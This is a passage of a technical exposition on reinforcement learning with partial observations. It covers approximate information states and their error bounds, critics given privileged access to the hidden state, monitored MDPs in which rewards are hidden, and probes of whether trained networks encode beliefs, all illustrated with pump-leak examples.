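$$\big|\mathbb E[R_t\mid h_t,a_t]-\hat r(z_t,a_t)\big|\le\varepsilon,\qquad d\big(\Pr(z_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t),\,\hat P(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big)\le\delta.$$

Here $d$ is a distance between probability distributions, such as total variation, which Subramanian and colleagues define as the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. At $\delta=0.02$, the predictor has assigned 1 percent of the probability to the wrong outcomes.

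The agent plans by running the usual backward recursion with $\hat r$ and $\hat P$, which gives an approximate value function $\hat V_t$. Each step adds the reward error $\varepsilon$, and a wrong prediction of the next summary adds at most $\delta$ times half the range of $\hat V$ at the next step. Over $T$ steps, the error in the estimated value is at most

$$\alpha=T\varepsilon+\delta\sum_{t=2}^{T}\tfrac12\,\mathrm{range}(\hat V_t),$$

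and the resulting policy is within $2\alpha$ of the best policy that uses the full history. The factor of 2 appears because the agent may undervalue the best policy by $\alpha$ and overvalue its own by the same amount.

Suppose that actual and predicted rewards lie between 0 and 1, with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.02$. The range of $\hat V_t$ is then at most the number of steps left. Over 10 steps, the agent loses at most $2\times(0.1+0.45)=1.1$ out of a possible 10. Over 100 steps, the bound is 101 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees nothing. The second term grows with the square of the horizon because prediction errors compound, with a wrong summary affecting every later reward.

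*Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) adapts this approach to agents that guard against the worst case by replacing the probabilities with sets of possible outcomes. Every pair of cost and next summary that is possible given the history must lie within $\varepsilon$ of a pair that is possible given the current summary, and vice versa. This definition applies to costs the agent observes. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves a bound on the loss from planning with such summaries, but describes its learning example as a toy problem.

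### Why predicting observations is not enough

Many methods train a memory to predict the next observation, since observations are plentiful and need no labels. Subramanian and colleagues show that this can replace the second condition, because an agent that can update the summary step by step and use it to predict the next observation can also predict the summary's next value. The condition on rewards is still needed, and it is the only one that requires the summary to keep information about a hidden tracker.

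For example, Pump E's alarm sounds with probability 0.5 on every run, regardless of what happened before, so a memory that stores nothing can predict that probability exactly. Training a memory only to predict alarms therefore doesn't require it to count them, even though the count is the only information the agent has for estimating the total harm.

This can change what the agent should do. Suppose pump E must run twice, and the agent can then choose to run it a third time for a reward of 1. If all three runs leak, the agent receives a penalty of 5.

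| Alarms in the first two runs | Probability | Both runs leaked | Expected reward for a third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | $-0.6$ |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.9 |

An agent that counts alarms stops after two of them and earns 0.525 on average. An agent with an empty memory does best by always running the pump, which earns 0.375 on average. The empty memory has $\delta=0$ because its next value is perfectly predictable, but its reward error $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.75 because one reward estimate has to stand for both $-0.6$ and 0.9. The theorem then allows a loss of up to 1.5. The actual loss is 0.6 after two alarms and 0.15 on average.

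Some hidden totals can still be recovered from a memory trained on observations. Pump A's past alarms help predict its future ones, so the memory has to learn about the fault. That knowledge and a count of the runs are enough to work out the total. A total is lost from memory when it depends on past conditions that no longer affect any signal.

Training a memory to predict observations can also make it retain irrelevant information. Subramanian and colleagues describe a visible state with two independent parts, only one of which affects the reward. That part is an information state by itself, even though it doesn't predict the other. A network trained to predict every observation would use capacity on the irrelevant part, such as a television showing static in the corner of a robot's camera image.

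### Teaching the memory what to keep

The memory will keep a tracker only if its training targets depend on the tracker. If the agent receives a final reward of $U(\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the total, the reward condition requires the last summary to predict $U(\tau)$ as well as the full history does. The condition on the next summary then extends this requirement to every earlier step. The reward has to be a target, not an input, so that the agent can still compute its summary if it doesn't see the reward after deployment. The definition of Subramanian and colleagues allows this because its history contains only observations and actions.

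Subramanian and colleagues propose learning the summary and its predictors by minimising a weighted average of $\varepsilon^2$ and $\delta^2$. In practice, a network minimises its average error on the training histories, while the bound depends on the largest error for any history. The largest error can be much greater than the average when a penalty comes only at the end. If ignoring the total causes a squared error of 0.25 at the last of 100 steps and none before it, the average squared error is only 0.0025, so the training loss looks low although the reward error at the last step is 0.5.

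The designer can strengthen the signal by giving each change in $U(\tau)$ as a reward when it happens, as Laschos and colleagues do for visible totals. This doesn't help much with a hard cap, because $U$ changes only when the total crosses the cap. The designer can instead train the memory to predict the tracker at every step, as the TDM detectors were trained to predict machine states. The target should then be the distribution of the total, because the mean alone doesn't distinguish pump A from pump B.

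Such labels need someone to measure the harm during training, which is easiest in a simulator.

### Critics that see the hidden state

A simulator can provide the hidden state and the total at every step, and training can use this information without giving it to the policy. In actor-critic methods, a policy chooses the actions while a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. Training makes an action more likely if the critic's estimate for it is higher than for the alternatives. Since the agent doesn't need the critic after training, the critic can take hidden information as input while the policy receives only the history.

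In a POMDP, the hidden state $s$ doesn't determine the value on its own, as it would in an MDP. The policy's later actions depend on the history, so the same state can be worth more after one history than after another. Baisero and Amato proved in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) that a critic given the state in place of the history is biased in general, and that giving it both removes the bias.

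For example, suppose an agent must say whether pump A is faulty and receives a reward of 1 if it is right. It can first run a test that is right 80 percent of the time, which reduces its reward by 0.1. Currently, it runs the test half of the time and answers according to the result, and it guesses the other half. The expected reward is $0.8-0.1=0.7$ with testing and 0.5 with guessing.

If a critic's only input is the state, its estimate averages over cases in which the agent has tested and cases in which it hasn't. It therefore assigns 0.65 to the moment before the answer, whether the pump is faulty or sound. Critics usually learn an action's value by adding the immediate reward to their own estimate for the next state. Testing doesn't change the pump, so this critic assigns $0.65-0.1=0.55$ to testing and 0.65 to skipping the test. Training on these values makes the agent test less and less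 often until it only guesses.

If the critic also sees the history, it can tell that the agent has tested. Its value for history $h$, state $s$ and action $a$ averages out correctly over the belief:

$$Q(h,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,Q(h,s,a).$$

After an alarm, the agent will answer "faulty", which is worth 1 if the pump is faulty and 0 if it is sound. The average of these values, weighted by the belief, is 0.8, which is correct. The identity is the law of total expectation again, so it also holds if we add a hidden total to the state. In the example with pump E, a critic that receives the total as input values the third run at $-1.5$ if both earlier runs leaked and at 1 otherwise. After two alarms, these values average to $0.64\times(-1.5)+0.36\times1=-0.6$, as in the table. The policy still has to use its own memory to distinguish two alarms from one, because the critic gives it no information after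 training.

Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) compare error bounds for linear critics in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They find that giving the critic the state removes error terms that arise when the agent's memory confuses histories with different beliefs. This suggests that a privileged critic helps most while the memory is still poor. However, a comparison of upper bounds doesn't prove that such a critic will speed up learning on every task, and linear critics are much simpler than the networks used in practice.

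Copying an expert that sees the hidden state is riskier. An expert that can see a fault never tests for it, so an agent that copies the expert never tests either and has to guess.

### When training hides the reward as well

So far the reward or the tracker has been available during training. Sometimes it isn't, for instance when a person has to provide it and isn't always there. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a model for this, the monitored MDP. The agent sees the state of the environment, but at each step a separate process called the monitor determines whether it receives the true reward or a blank, written $\bot$. The monitor has its own states and actions, such as a button that switches it on, and can give a negative reward when the agent uses it. The goal is to maximise the sum of all true rewards, including those the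 agent never sees, and the monitor's rewards.

Standard exploration can fail here even on tiny problems. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes an agent in a corridor with a small coin nearby on the left and a large coin far away on the right. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which gives a negative reward. Many algorithms explore by assuming that anything untried is excellent and correcting this when they see the reward. When this agent picks up the small coin without pushing the button, it sees no reward, so it doesn't correct its estimate. Both coins still look equally good and the small one is closer, so it takes the small coin every time and never pushes the button.

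Parisi and colleagues separate exploration from the estimated rewards. Their agent finds the state-action pair it has tried least often and computes $\log t/N$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far and $N$ is the number of times it has tried that pair. If the ratio is above a threshold, the agent goes to that pair. Otherwise, it takes the action it thinks best. With a threshold of 1, after 10,000 steps it explores only if it has tried some pair nine times or fewer. To navigate, it learns how quickly it can reach each pair, which it can always observe.

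They prove that the agent's behaviour converges to an optimal policy if the states and actions are finite, the agent can reach every combination from every other, it can observe every reward under some circumstances, and the monitor never shows a false reward. They tested the method with five monitors, ranging from one that hides nonzero rewards half of the time to one that requires a correct sequence of penalised actions. It was the only method that found the optimal policy in the vast majority of the 100 runs in every setting.

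A plain average of the visible rewards can be wrong even though the monitor must be truthful. Suppose a pump leaks in half of its runs, and the monitor reports every clean run but only half of the leaks. Every report is true, but leaks make up only a third of the reports.

#### Rewards that nobody ever sees

If some rewards are never visible, several reward functions fit everything the agent can observe. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call a monitored MDP solvable if one policy is optimal for all of these functions and unsolvable otherwise. In the extreme case, which they call hopeless, every policy is optimal for at least one of these functions, as when the agent never sees any reward. More data doesn't help with an unsolvable problem, because the data would look the same whichever of these functions were true.

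Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, aim for a guarantee that is still possible. Their algorithm assumes that every reward it has never observed is the lowest possible, and looks for the best policy under that assumption. The true rewards can't be lower, so the policy's real value is at least its value under the assumption. However, the agent may miss a better outcome. For example, if one door leads to gold and another leads to either a snake or a larger treasure, and the agent can never see which, it takes the gold.

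If the agent assumed the worst about unseen rewards too early, it would stop trying to observe them. The algorithm therefore runs some episodes only to observe rewards it hasn't seen yet. In these episodes, it computes an upper bound on the chance that another attempt will reveal the reward. After $n$ failed attempts, this bound is $1-e^{-\beta/n}$, where $\beta$ sets the confidence level. With $\beta=3$ and $n=100$, the bound is about 3 percent.

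With high probability, the algorithm is within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case value on all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that number grows as

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\epsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho},$$

where $H$ is the longest episode and $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero probability of observing a reward. A monitor that works half as often can double the number of poor steps. Kazemipour and colleagues show in a simpler setting that the dependence on $\rho$ can't be improved much.

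In their main test, the shortcut to a treasure chest crosses cells with a reward of $-10$ that the agent never sees. The algorithm learned to avoid these cells, even with a monitor that showed other rewards only 5 percent of the time. The earlier method of Parisi and colleagues, which started with random guesses about the rewards, kept entering them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that pessimistic starting guesses would have fixed this in the long run. Their algorithm did better on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other 5. With information about how the monitor worked, it needed 30 percent fewer steps in the test with the 5 percent monitor.

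#### Guessing hidden rewards from visible ones

These algorithms count visits to every state, which is impossible in large problems. Mohammedalamen and Bowling use neural networks instead. Their robot waters plants in a grid with more than $10^{21}$ states. A reward model learns from the visible rewards and estimates the hidden ones.

In one task, the robot can request monitoring for a step, which reduces its reward by 0.2. With the reward model, it learned to water the plants and to stop requesting monitoring. A robot that treated hidden rewards as 0 kept requesting it, since watering a plant without monitoring appeared to earn nothing. Another robot, which discarded the steps with hidden rewards, requested monitoring whenever it watered a plant.

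In the next task, the robot sees rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, since plants on the right could have different rewards. The robot watered both halves almost equally well, because the reward model predicted similar rewards for similar plants. That prediction was correct here, but the robot had no way to check it.

That assumption is false in the third task, where Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti to the right half, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The robot never saw this penalty and watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although they looked different. The reward model's squared error was over two billion times larger on hidden rewards than on visible ones, whereas in the second task the two errors were about the same. The ratio exaggerates the problem because the error on visible rewards was almost 0, but the model was still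 badly wrong about the cacti.

They then trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. At each step of optimising the policy, the cautious version draws ten of these models and uses only the one under which the policy does worst. The robot now saw both plants and cacti on the left, and the right half also contained unfamiliar plants. The robot with a single reward model watered one unfamiliar type about 4 times per episode, with a wide margin of error, and the cautious robot watered it about a fifth as often. The cautious robot watered ordinary plants slightly more often than before.

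This kind of caution depends on the models disagreeing. In the last task, they had all been trained on a plant that shouldn't be watered, so their predictions about new plants could differ. If the robot has only ever seen plants that need water, as in the third task, all 500 models might predict that a cactus needs water too.

The theorems about monitored MDPs assume that the agent sees the state, so they don't apply directly to the pumps. A hidden state makes the problem harder, because the agent can't tell which rewards came from the same state. Two runs of pump E with the same alarm can cause different harm, and an agent that never learns the harm of any run can't learn how reliable the alarm is.

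### Do trained memories contain beliefs?

A network that has learned to act well from its history may have learned something like the exact belief. Researchers test this on problems where they can compute the exact belief. They train a probe, a small model, to predict that belief from the network's internal state.

In *Recurrent Networks, Hidden States and Beliefs in Partially Observable Environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) studied recurrent networks that learn to estimate the value of actions. They report that the network's internal state shared more information with the belief as training went on, and that agents with more shared information received more reward. The shared information fell during training for parts of the environment's state that didn't matter for good decisions. Information about a hidden total that has no effect on the reward should fade from the network's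 memory in the same way.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, trained transformers only to predict the next symbol generated by small random processes with hidden states. A linear function of the activations closely matched the exact beliefs about the hidden state, including distinctions that mattered only for later symbols. The hidden state in these processes affects which symbols come next. The same training on pump E's alarms would not lead a transformer to store the total harm, because the total harm doesn't affect later alarms.

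A probe's results also depend on its target and its power. For pump A, a network could store only $d$, the number of alarms minus the number of silences. This is enough to determine the exact belief in a fault, $1/(1+4^{-d})$. A linear probe would recover the logarithm of the odds exactly but only approximate the probability. If the network merely stores its past signals, a powerful probe can compute the belief from them, so the probe's success is little evidence that the network computes the belief.

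For hidden trackers, the probe should test for the joint belief over the hidden state and the total, because probing each separately would miss their correlation. Average accuracy can also hide large errors on rare histories. If the probability of exceeding a cap is 0.5 after 1 percent of histories and 0 after the rest, a memory that always gives 0 has an average error of only 0.005.

Even if a probe reads the total perfectly, the agent may not use that belief to choose its actions. One way to check is to change the internal state so that the probe reads a higher total, and see whether the agent becomes more careful. If it keeps running the pump as before, either its decisions don't depend on the total or they depend on a part of the network that the probe missed.
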